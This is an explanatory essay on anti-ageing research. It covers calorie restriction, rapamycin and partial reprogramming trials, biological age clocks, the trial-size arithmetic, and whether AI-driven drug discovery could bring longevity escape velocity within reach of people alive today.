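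Two studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, which ran between 1987 and 2017, had conflicting results. Monkeys on restricted diets lived significantly longer than the controls at the University of Wisconsin, but not at the National Institute on Aging. The Wisconsin controls were heavier, so the diet may have helped mainly by preventing the harm of overeating. The studies also used different foods and started some monkeys at different ages. According to Austad and colleagues, people who have severely restricted their food for years show few obvious advantages over others who are equally lean.

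Lamming reports preliminary results from a study of rapamycin in 66 middle-aged marmosets, small monkeys that age much faster than people. Those on the drug lived about 15% longer. TPR's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) reports that researchers had hoped for a larger effect. An ongoing trial in pet dogs had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 but has no results yet. It is designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan.

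### Partial reprogramming

Slowing ageing helps people less the older they are. Partial reprogramming attracts so much interest because it aims to reverse ageing instead. It briefly switches on genes that return a cell to a younger state without changing its type.

A nerve cell and a liver cell contain the same genes but use different ones. Chemical marks on the DNA help control which genes are active, and these epigenetic marks become disordered with age. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair believes that ageing comes largely from this loss of information and less from irreversible damage. If he is right, restoring the marks could make an old cell work like a young one. It could not revive dead cells or correct mutations in the DNA.

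In 2006, the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues found that four genes, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC, can reset the marks almost completely. The proteins these genes make, now called the Yamanaka factors, switch many other genes on or off. If all four genes stay active for long enough, an adult cell becomes a stem cell that can develop into almost any type. The cell is young again, but it no longer does the job the body needs from it as a skin or nerve cell. In 2010 the biologists Prim Singh and Fred Zacouto therefore proposed using the factors to restore youth while keeping the cell's identity, according to The News International's *Can aging be reversed?*

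Reprogramming can cause cancer in two ways. The c-MYC gene makes cells divide and is strongly linked to tumours, so many researchers leave it out and use only the other three genes. But if those three stay on too long, cells can lose their specialised identity, stop working properly and start to grow uncontrollably, as Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains. Treating a whole body would be especially hard if some types of cell change more easily than others, because a dose too weak for one organ might be too strong for another.

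In 2016, Juan Carlos Izpisúa Belmonte and his colleagues switched the factors on and off in cycles in living mice. Mice with progeria, a disease that resembles fast ageing, lived longer. In normal old mice, damaged muscle and pancreas tissue regenerated better. The longer lifespans are weak evidence about normal ageing, because the treatment may have acted on something specific to progeria.

The first human trial began in 2026. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported in June that the first participant had received ER-100, a treatment made by Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded. The method had earlier restored vision in old mice and monkeys, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*. The trial will include about 12 people with glaucoma and six who have lost sight because too little blood reached the optic nerve.

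A doctor injects the eye with a harmless virus that carries the genes OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4 into the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. The genes stay off until the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic. The patient takes it every day for eight weeks, then stops, which should switch the genes off. The company chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there. Researchers will follow the participants for five years to watch for cancer and other late effects.

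On 8 October 2026, Life Biosciences (2026) announced results from the end of the eight weeks for the first three participants, all of whom had glaucoma. None had a serious side effect, and the safety board recommended moving to a dose three times as high. Two of the three could detect fainter lights than before in at least 28% of the places tested in their field of vision. In *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, Park (2026) called these changes early signs of improved vision.

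Glaucoma rarely improves by itself, so the result is encouraging. But the test depends on patients signalling when they notice a light, and people can get better at it with practice. The trial has no untreated group, so it cannot measure the effect of practice. It will also provide little evidence about the cancer risk in other tissues, because the treated nerve cells do not normally divide, unlike cells in the gut or bone marrow.

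NewLimit, a Californian company, uses a different method in the liver. Its treatment uses tiny fat particles, like those in some Covid-19 vaccines, to deliver mRNA, which carries temporary instructions for making proteins. Cells make the reprogramming proteins for a while and then break down the mRNA, so the treatment needs no antibiotic switch. The company used AI to help search for combinations of factors. It won't disclose which factors it chose, except that there are fewer than ten.

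NewLimit says its "prototype medicine" reversed cell age in old human liver cells, BioSpace reports in *NewLimit snags $435M after seeing age reversal in human liver cells*. In old mice, it improved the liver's ability to regenerate. Old mice normally stay heavily sedated for hours after being given alcohol, but the treated ones coped as well as young mice, chief executive Jacob Kimmel told Fierce Biotech for *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*. The company plans a first human trial, in people with fatty livers, for 2027. As of June 2026, it had not yet published its detailed data in a scientific journal, Naked Science noted in *Биотехнологи впервые «омолодили» клетки печени человека и готовятся к испытаниям на людях*.

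### Drug trials in people

Several small trials have given rapamycin or similar drugs to healthy older people. In one, people over 65 took everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks and then responded better to a flu vaccine. In a later trial, another mTOR inhibitor reduced the number of laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections, but not the number of people with symptoms.

The longest trial of rapamycin for healthy ageing is PEARL, run by the company AgelessRx. Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) report its results in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*. In the trial, 114 people completed 48 weeks of taking a placebo or one of two doses of rapamycin once a week. The main measure, fat around the internal organs, did not change significantly. Women on the higher dose gained about 6% more lean tissue than women on the placebo and reported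 less pain. However, only eight women took the higher dose, and the researchers compared many outcomes by sex and dose, so some differences would probably appear by chance. Partway through, the researchers also learned that their capsules put only about a third as much drug into the blood as the standard product. PEARL therefore shows that a very low dose is fairly safe for a year, but it provides little evidence on whether rapamycin slows ageing.

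Another trial assigned 40 inactive adults to 13 weeks of exercise with either rapamycin or a placebo. The researchers expected the drug to increase the benefits of exercise, but people taking it improved less at standing up repeatedly from a chair than those on the placebo, and one developed pneumonia. Rapamycin can also raise blood sugar and blood fats. Even so, at least 18,000 people are taking it on private prescriptions to try to slow ageing, according to Lamming.

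The best-known planned trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME), has still not started after nearly a decade of efforts to fund it. It would follow 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 79, at 14 American research centres, according to Khaberni's *مفاجأة علمية.. دواء سكري شائع قد يصبح علاجا لإبطاء الشيخوخة* (September 2026). The trial would cost about $50 million, and no company stands to earn much if it succeeds, because metformin is off-patent and very cheap.

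The case for metformin has also weakened. The drug appeared to slow brain ageing by about six years in male monkeys treated for 40 months, but the Interventions Testing Program could not confirm earlier reports that it lengthens the lives of mice. Austad and colleagues think that researchers choosing a drug today might pick a different one, such as one related to canagliflozin.

A trial called VITAL-H has a better chance of producing results soon. Researchers in San Antonio plan to give 726 people in their sixties rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo for three years. They have up to $38 million from a US government agency. They will measure movement, thinking, senses, vitality and biological markers rather than lifespan, which would take decades to study, as TPR reported in March 2026.

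### How many people and years a trial would need

No human trial has shown longer life because none has come close to the necessary size. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial must record to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and two groups of equal size:

deaths needed = 31.4 / (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the risk of death in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. If the drug cuts the risk by 20%, *r* is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, the trial needs about 2,800, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

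Enough people must take part for that many to die. At American death rates, about 10% of 70-year-olds die within five years and 25% within ten. The table combines these figures with the Gompertz law for three imaginary treatments that begin at 70. The first immediately reduces the risk of death by 20%. The second slows ageing by a fifth, which would lengthen life by 25% if it worked from birth, about as much as rapamycin does in mice. The third stops ageing completely, so the risk of death stays what it was at 70.

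| Length of trial | 20% lower risk at once | Ageing slowed by a fifth | Ageing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6,700 people | 140,000 people | 6,300 people |
| 10 years | 2,800 people | 14,000 people | 700 people |
| 20 years | 1,100 people | 1,300 people | 70 people |

A drug that slows ageing is hard to test because it does almost nothing at first. If a drug slowed ageing by a fifth, people who started taking it at 70 would have the bodies of 74-year-olds at 75, and their risk of death would be only 9% lower than that of untreated people. A five-year trial in 80-year-olds, who die at a higher rate, could be smaller but would still need about 60,000 people. Real trials would need more, since volunteers tend to be healthier than average and some stop taking their pills.

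With 3,000 people in their early seventies, a five-year trial would record only about 330 deaths, roughly half the number needed to detect even a 20% reduction in risk. TAME would therefore also count common diseases of old age, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, which many more participants would develop. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted this kind of combined measure in discussions with the trial's organisers. But a drug could delay these diseases without affecting the other things that make old people frail.

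By the same arithmetic, radical treatments would need much smaller trials than drugs with modest effects. If a therapy gave 70-year-olds the death rates of 50-year-olds, a five-year trial with a few hundred people could show it. But five years of low death rates would not show how long people would eventually live, and a treatment that caused cancer only after ten years would look safe.

### What biological age clocks can replace

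Biological age clocks could make trials much shorter if they worked as a substitute for counting deaths. To build one, researchers take blood or tissue from many people and measure hundreds or thousands of features, such as proteins or chemical marks on DNA. A computer then finds the combination of features that best predicts each person's age or remaining lifespan. If a 60-year-old's measurements look like those of a typical 70-year-old, the clock gives a biological age of 70.

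Austad and colleagues compare such a clock to a car's odometer, which records distance travelled. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, researchers have to read the clock at least twice, years apart. They would prefer a measurement like a speedometer, which shows the current rate of ageing in a single reading. A blood test called DunedinPACE is meant to do this in people. Austad and colleagues propose 12 other possible measures, based on changes that mice share when diets, drugs or mutations slow their ageing. In mice, such measures could make screening about four times faster and 20 times cheaper.

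A protein clock can predict age without measuring what causes ageing. Grey hair is also a good sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. A drug might likewise change the proteins in the clock without affecting whatever makes people die.

In a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, six protein clocks gave signs of a younger biological age in treated patients. Garth (2026) explains in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that slower ageing is difficult to separate from successful treatment of the disease. A sick person's blood may look older than it should, and recovery would make it look younger even if the drug had no effect on ageing.

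An experiment in mice shows that these methods are promising but risky to rely on. Researchers trained a computer model on blood from untreated male mice and from males given four of five life-extending treatments, then tested it on the fifth. The model correctly predicted longer life whichever treatment they left out. But when they tested it on females, it also predicted longer life for those taking canagliflozin and 17α-estradiol, two drugs that don't lengthen the lives of female mice. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sexes share some of the changes, but for someone using the model to choose a drug, these predictions would be false positives.

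Clocks can already help researchers compare doses or decide which of several drugs to test first, where a mistake wastes only time and money. They cannot yet show that a drug lengthens human life or that it is safe to take for decades. To learn which clocks to trust, researchers would need to test them on several drugs known to slow ageing in people, and they will have to prove that the first such drug works in a trial that counts diseases or deaths.

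## Whether AI is speeding up medicine enough

Researchers who want to treat ageing must find a treatment that works in people and then spend years proving that it does. People who expect radical life extension within the lifetimes of people alive today think AI will greatly shorten both steps. So far, AI has sped up the search for drugs far more than the testing.

### Amodei's compressed century

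The best-known argument comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that biology and medicine will make the next 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of "powerful AI" being built. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

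Amodei first asks what would hold such a system back. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he doubts greater intelligence would help them much. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Habits and laws, including the rules for clinical trials, also slow progress. He expects these limits to dominate at first and AI to find ways around many of them later, for instance by inventing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

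Amodei's optimism rests on the claim that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than long experiments. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to run some experiments in sequence and repeat them when they fail.

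CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the system does in bacteria. It was also clear only in hindsight that CRISPR mattered, so a brilliant researcher in the 1980s would have had to follow up many other curiosities that led nowhere. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, argues that many of biology's limits are physical. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, and they would need many more experiments to build an accurate computer model of a whole cell.

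Amodei's forecast includes a doubling of human lifespan to 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century. He adds that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live 200 years. He thinks people might reach longevity escape velocity once lifespan reaches 150, though he says biology may not allow it. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling within five to ten years "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

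The case for a second doubling of lifespan is the weakest part of Amodei's essay. The first doubling came mostly from saving children, as he acknowledges. A second would require a treatment for ageing, and the earlier trend is not evidence about whether one will be found. The best drug combinations in mice extend lifespan by about 35%, and by much less when treatment starts late. Amodei says the most important missing tool may be a reliable measure of human ageing, so that trials need not run for decades. Biological age clocks can't yet provide that measure.

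### What Amodei and Hassabis said in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is as hopeful as Amodei. He believes AI will help cure every disease within a decade, according to the June interview *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026). In August he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he leads. He told staff in a message, made public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

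Hassabis's own schedule is hard to fit into a decade. He expects Isomorphic's full system for designing drugs to be ready in five to ten years and sees clinical trials as the harder problem after that, Hvylya reports. He had promised a first human trial by the end of 2025, the blog stephenvantran (2026) notes. According to Fortune (2026), the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing in February 2026, and he hoped to start trials by the end of that year. He told the magazine that moving drug discovery from laboratories to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient".

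Amodei has kept his long-range forecast but is more modest about the present. In July 2026 he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' inexperience with it and the infrastructure around science. In August he wrote that he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years and some early glimmers in the coming months", according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to go public and, the Axios article reports, was using its plans in health care to reassure investors.

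People who run drug companies are far less hopeful. In Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said a technology leader had told him that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years, a claim Leiden called "complete BS." Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug, according to Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. That was a fair test of those companies' tools on one set of data, but it is a poor guide to what a much more capable system might do.

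### Medicines designed with AI

As of late 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved any AI-designed drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Chemists designed it with AI, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. In two large trials, 61% and 52% of patients saw their skin improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, as Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports. In another trial, the drug completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, an existing pill. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, has tested it in nearly 3,000 people and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

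Zasocitinib is good evidence that AI can help design a better molecule. But Sotyktu already blocked the same protein, TYK2, so chemists knew what to target. Researchers still disagree about what to target in ageing. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, says AI has largely not solved the problem of choosing the right target, according to MedCity News (2026).

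Rentosertib, the drug for scarred lungs that gave younger readings on six protein clocks, is a better test of AI's ability to choose a target. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a cause of the scarring, then helped design a molecule that blocks it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 people on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The disease normally gets steadily worse, so any improvement is notable. But the groups were so small that the margins of error overlap, and a larger and longer trial is needed to find out whether the drug works.

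Most drugs that look promising at this stage fail. The table gives the share that passed each stage between 2011 and 2020, according to *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, a report by the American biotechnology trade group BIO and two partners.

| Stage | Main question | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough to continue? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 29% |
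| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |
| All four | | 8% |

AI-designed drugs have done better than ordinary drugs in the early stages. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 passed phase 1. This is plausible, because AI is good at screening out molecules that the body absorbs badly or that are obviously toxic. Only 4 of 10 passed phase 2, where a drug fails if its designers misunderstood the disease. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the ordinary rate of 29% is well inside that range.

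The AI result closest to ageing itself is in partial reprogramming. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to lengthen healthy life, trained a small language model on protein data and used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, SOX2 and KLF4. In August 2025 they announced that the best new versions made cells produce over 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural proteins did. More than 30% of the model's SOX2 designs beat the natural version, compared with usually less than 10% in conventional searches.

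AI can improve the factors used to reprogram cells, at least in laboratory dishes. But those markers appear as a cell turns into a stem cell, and a doctor rejuvenating someone's liver would want to stop well before that point. Only experiments in animals and people can show whether stronger factors would allow a shorter treatment or make it easier to go too far and cause cancer.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

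AI systems now also plan research. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments by having several AI agents debate and rank ideas. Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, found a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, though people still had to carry out its experiments. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that both systems did in hours the reading and analysis that usually takes a team weeks or months.

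Anthropic wants to go further and make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reports that the company has opened its own laboratories for physical experiments. In June 2026 it launched Claude Science, which can carry out an analysis from a single instruction, such as to screen for a promising compound. R&D World (2026) pointed out that the company did not say what it would do with any promising drugs it found. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still lists the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically do as a significant constraint.

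A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), suggests that this gap is growing. The 637 scientists surveyed in the United States and Britain said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the delay moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

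A scientist who saves seven hours on 40 hours' work is about 1.2 times as fast, while Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup. This doesn't refute him, because his forecast assumes AI more powerful than today's systems, but the growing backlog is what his critics would expect. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and two of the organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI.

OpenAI researchers analysed 580,000 messages from 1,819 academics and surveyed 251 scientists, who said ChatGPT made them about twice as fast at research tasks. About half thought it could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). The participants had chosen to join a programme for academic users, so they were probably keener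 on AI than most scientists.

If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, a list of a thousand helps only if someone can pick the right ten. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, makes this point in Buntz's *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (2025). *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing each test by its plausibility, its cost and how much uncertainty the result would remove. For example, if 50 proposed drugs all depend on the same theory of why cells age, an experiment that could disprove the theory should come first. It would not produce a drug, but disproving the theory would make the 50 drug tests unnecessary. AI could help a great deal with such choices, so a long backlog need not mean that progress has stalled. Deciding how to validate AI's ideas is now the most urgent question for science funders, according to Google DeepMind's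 *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

AI may also be steering scientists towards the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%, as Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* recounts. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools first, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output. The narrowing matters for Amodei's argument because he says the great discoveries often come from small projects that few people thought promising.

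### The effect of faster discovery on the total time

Faster discovery alone is not enough. Suppose a new drug takes 14 years, with four for discovery and ten for everything after it, mainly trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, those four years become 0.4, and the total falls only to 10.4 years.

| What changes | Years from first research to approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.0 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 10.4 |
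| Discovery instantaneous | 10.0 |
| Later stages twice as fast, discovery as now | 9.0 |
| Discovery ten times faster, later stages twice as fast | 5.4 |
| Discovery ten times faster, later stages one year | 1.4 |

Doubling the speed of the later stages saves more time than making discovery instantaneous. Narasimhan's estimate fits this pattern. At the launch of Claude Science, he said that about 60% of a 12-year timeline is spent waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond, according to MedCity News. He thinks AI could cut the total to seven or eight years, which would mean removing almost every delay except those roughly 7.2 years of waiting.

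Amodei could reply that the table follows a single drug, while he is counting discoveries per year. Ten times as many drugs could start trials next year, and ten times as many might then win approval a decade later, even if no single drug is developed any faster.

About 8% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and Narasimhan thinks AI might double this to 16%. If it did, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the present number of trials. To get ten times as many, companies would have to run five times as many trials, with five times as many volunteers, doctors and hospitals, which AI does not supply.

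Parallel work also can't help where each step depends on the last. De Grey's route to escape velocity needs successive generations of therapy, because researchers may not learn what the first one failed to repair until people have used it. Two generations at 14 years each take 28 years, or almost 21 if only discovery gets faster.

### Which later stages could shrink

Paperwork and organisation are the easiest parts to shorten. In one demonstration, Anthropic's software wrote a study report for regulators in minutes, a job that usually takes several days. But Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, said AI could not speed up clinical trials themselves, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI puts the average length of trials at nearly 7.5 years.

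Amodei disagrees with his colleague, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large groups and long periods to detect a benefit. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials of better drugs might take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this common view flawed and says a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

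Two examples support Amodei. His father died of hepatitis C a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95% of patients, as Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* recounts. Doctors could test those drugs quickly because a blood test showed within months whether the virus had gone. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines after about nine months of trials and other work. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, 162 people who received the placebo fell ill, compared with only eight who received the vaccine, so the benefit was obvious.

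In both cases the drug was powerful and the result came soon. A treatment that stopped ageing could be just as powerful, but its benefit would take years to show. A treatment that reversed ageing would be quicker to test if it restored eyesight or muscle within weeks. Regulators could approve it for those benefits while researchers waited to see whether people lived longer.

Fewer failures would help too. Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey, whom Rawat quotes, says about a quarter of middle- and late-stage failures come from "off-target" effects, where a drug acts on something it was not meant to touch. Current AI models predict these effects poorly. If AI could prevent all of these failures, and the rescued drugs had no other faults, the success rates in the table above would rise from 29% to 47% in phase 2 and from 58% to 68% in phase 3. Overall success would rise from 8% to 15%,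 nearly the doubling that Narasimhan hopes for.

### Whether simulated patients could replace people

Testing drugs on simulated patients would save the most time. Regulators already accept simulated patients for narrow purposes. In 2008 the FDA allowed researchers to test software that controls insulin pumps on a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. The model works because doctors understand how insulin lowers blood sugar, can measure both every few minutes and have data from many real patients. Researchers still had to test the pumps on people afterwards.

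Another use is to predict how each volunteer would do without treatment. A model trained on past patients' records forecasts, say, how quickly a new patient's memory will decline. Researchers then compare the actual result with the forecast, which removes some of the natural variation between people. If the correlation between forecasts and results is *r*, the number of participants needed falls by a fraction of about *r*². A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and one of 0.7 by about half. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind from the company Unlearn. The method makes trials smaller, but each patient still has to take the drug for as long as before.

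The United States has also become more open to simulation in drug testing. In December 2022 Congress removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals, so companies can offer evidence from computer models or human tissue instead. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with antibodies. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI, the agency asks companies to state exactly what question they are using a model to answer and to show that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. None of these changes lets a company replace the human trials that test whether a new drug works.

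The obstacle for ageing research is a lack of data on treated people. A model could learn from millions of patient records how untreated 70-year-olds decline, but not what happens to someone ten years after partial reprogramming, because nobody was treated that long ago. A superintelligence might predict more from cells and animals than human researchers can, but someone would still have to treat people and wait to find out whether its predictions were right.

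## Models of who would live long enough, and of whether to hurry

Even if medicine eventually stops ageing, many people now alive will die first. Simple models can estimate who would live long enough to benefit at a given pace of progress. They are also relevant to how fast to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring the treatments sooner, each year spent making it safer means more people die before the treatments arrive, but launching it too early might kill everyone.

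### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Suppose medicine now adds 0.2 years of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes, and that this gain rises steadily to 1, the threshold for escape velocity, over the next *T* years. In the first year a person uses up one year of life and gets 0.2 back, a net loss of 0.8. The annual loss then shrinks steadily to zero, so it averages 0.4 years and totals 0.4*T*. Someone with 10 years left will therefore reach the threshold only if *T* is below 25, while someone with 40 years left can wait up to 100 years.

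Gains might rise like this if doctors could repair the damage of ageing instead of slowing it. In 2004 de Grey sorted the damage into seven kinds and proposed a therapy for each. To illustrate his argument, suppose that damage builds up by one unit a year and that doctors can repair half of it. Treatment takes a 60-year-old from 60 units down to 30, and the total is back at 60 when the patient is 90. Repeating the treatment then adds only 15 years, and after that 7.5, because the damage it can't repair keeps growing. By 120 that damage alone amounts to 60 units. But if doctors can repair three-quarters of all damage by the time the patient is 90, the total falls to 22.5 units and takes more than 37 years to return to 60.

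*A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (Phoenix and de Grey, 2007) presents a more detailed model, in which side effects of the body's own chemistry accumulate and interact until they cause death. The model closely reproduces the ages at which people die in populations with few deaths from outside causes. In its simulations, once therapies pass a certain level of effectiveness, improving them at a plausible rate is enough to extend life indefinitely. The match with real deaths is only weak support, since many different models of ageing produce the same exponential rise in death rates with age, known as the Gompertz law. The match also can't show that the therapies are possible or how quickly they would improve.

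### Who would still be alive

The simple arithmetic overstates the gains for old people, because 0.2 years is a typical gain in life expectancy at birth. Death rates at ages 75 to 84 in Western Europe fell by about 1.4% a year in the 2010s. That pace adds only about a month a year to an 80-year-old's remaining life expectancy.

The arithmetic is too harsh in one respect. An American man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and one of 61 has 21.04, according to US government figures in 24tv's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026). A man who survives the year loses only 0.75 years of life expectancy, because he is past the risk of dying at 60. But later progress can't help the men who die that year.

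A better calculation follows the risk of death. Suppose that death rates now fall by 1.4% a year, and that this pace rises steadily to about 9% a year, enough to cancel the increase in risk with each year of age under the Gompertz law. The table starts from American death rates for 2024 and shows roughly how many people would live until then.

| Age now | Average years left | Longest wait by the simple arithmetic | Alive if it takes 20 years | Alive if it takes 40 years |
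|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.0 | 80 years | 88% | 62% |
| 60 | 23.6 | 59 years | 74% | 34% |
| 70 | 16.0 | 40 years | 54% | 11% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 24 years | 20% | under 1% |
| 90 | 4.6 | 12 years | under 1% | almost none |

Four in five 80-year-olds would die before reaching a threshold 20 years away, although by the simple arithmetic a typical one could wait that long. The survivors, by then aged 100, would have a risk of death of about 10% a year. If it stayed there, they would live ten more years on average. People who are 50 today would reach the threshold at 70 with a risk below 1% a year and, if that also stayed constant, could expect to live more than another century.

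These figures are national averages. The richest Americans live about a dozen years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). A poor 60-year-old therefore has fewer years left than a rich one, and will probably also get new therapies later.

Both calculations assume that progress keeps accelerating. If yearly gains in remaining life expectancy rose from 0.2 to 0.6 years over two decades and then stayed there, someone with 40 years left would live about 90 more years, a huge improvement, but would still die of old age. *The longevity dividend* reports that most actuaries plan for small, steady gains, but it also describes a possible "leap" in which long good health keeps people alive until better treatments arrive.

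### Three forecasts

Kurzweil gives the earliest date. In June 2026 he predicted escape velocity by 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026), which puts the current gain in life expectancy at about five months for each year lived. If that gain rose steadily to twelve months over six years, a person's remaining life expectancy would fall by only 1.75 years in that time. By this simple arithmetic, even a typical 90-year-old would live to reach escape velocity.

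Five months a year is far above the recorded pace, about two months a year for men in Western Europe in the 2010s. Kurzweil expects computers to generate and test millions of possible treatments, with trials on simulated people by 2030, but the data needed to simulate a new treatment for ageing don't yet exist. 24tv reports that he has also put the date at 2029 and the current gain at four months a year.

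Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that escape velocity gives people enough time for nanomedicine, meaning treatment with molecule-sized devices, to cure whatever parts of ageing remain. Gander quotes the passage in *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise*. On this view the first treatments don't have to cure ageing completely, but the forecast depends on two advances, since people who gained a few years from better drugs would then need a technology that doesn't yet exist.

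De Grey's dates have been later and more cautious. In 2004 he thought effective rejuvenation was probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. By 2007 he expected something equivalent to a cure "within only a few decades". He later gave a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036, according to *Longevity escape velocity*.

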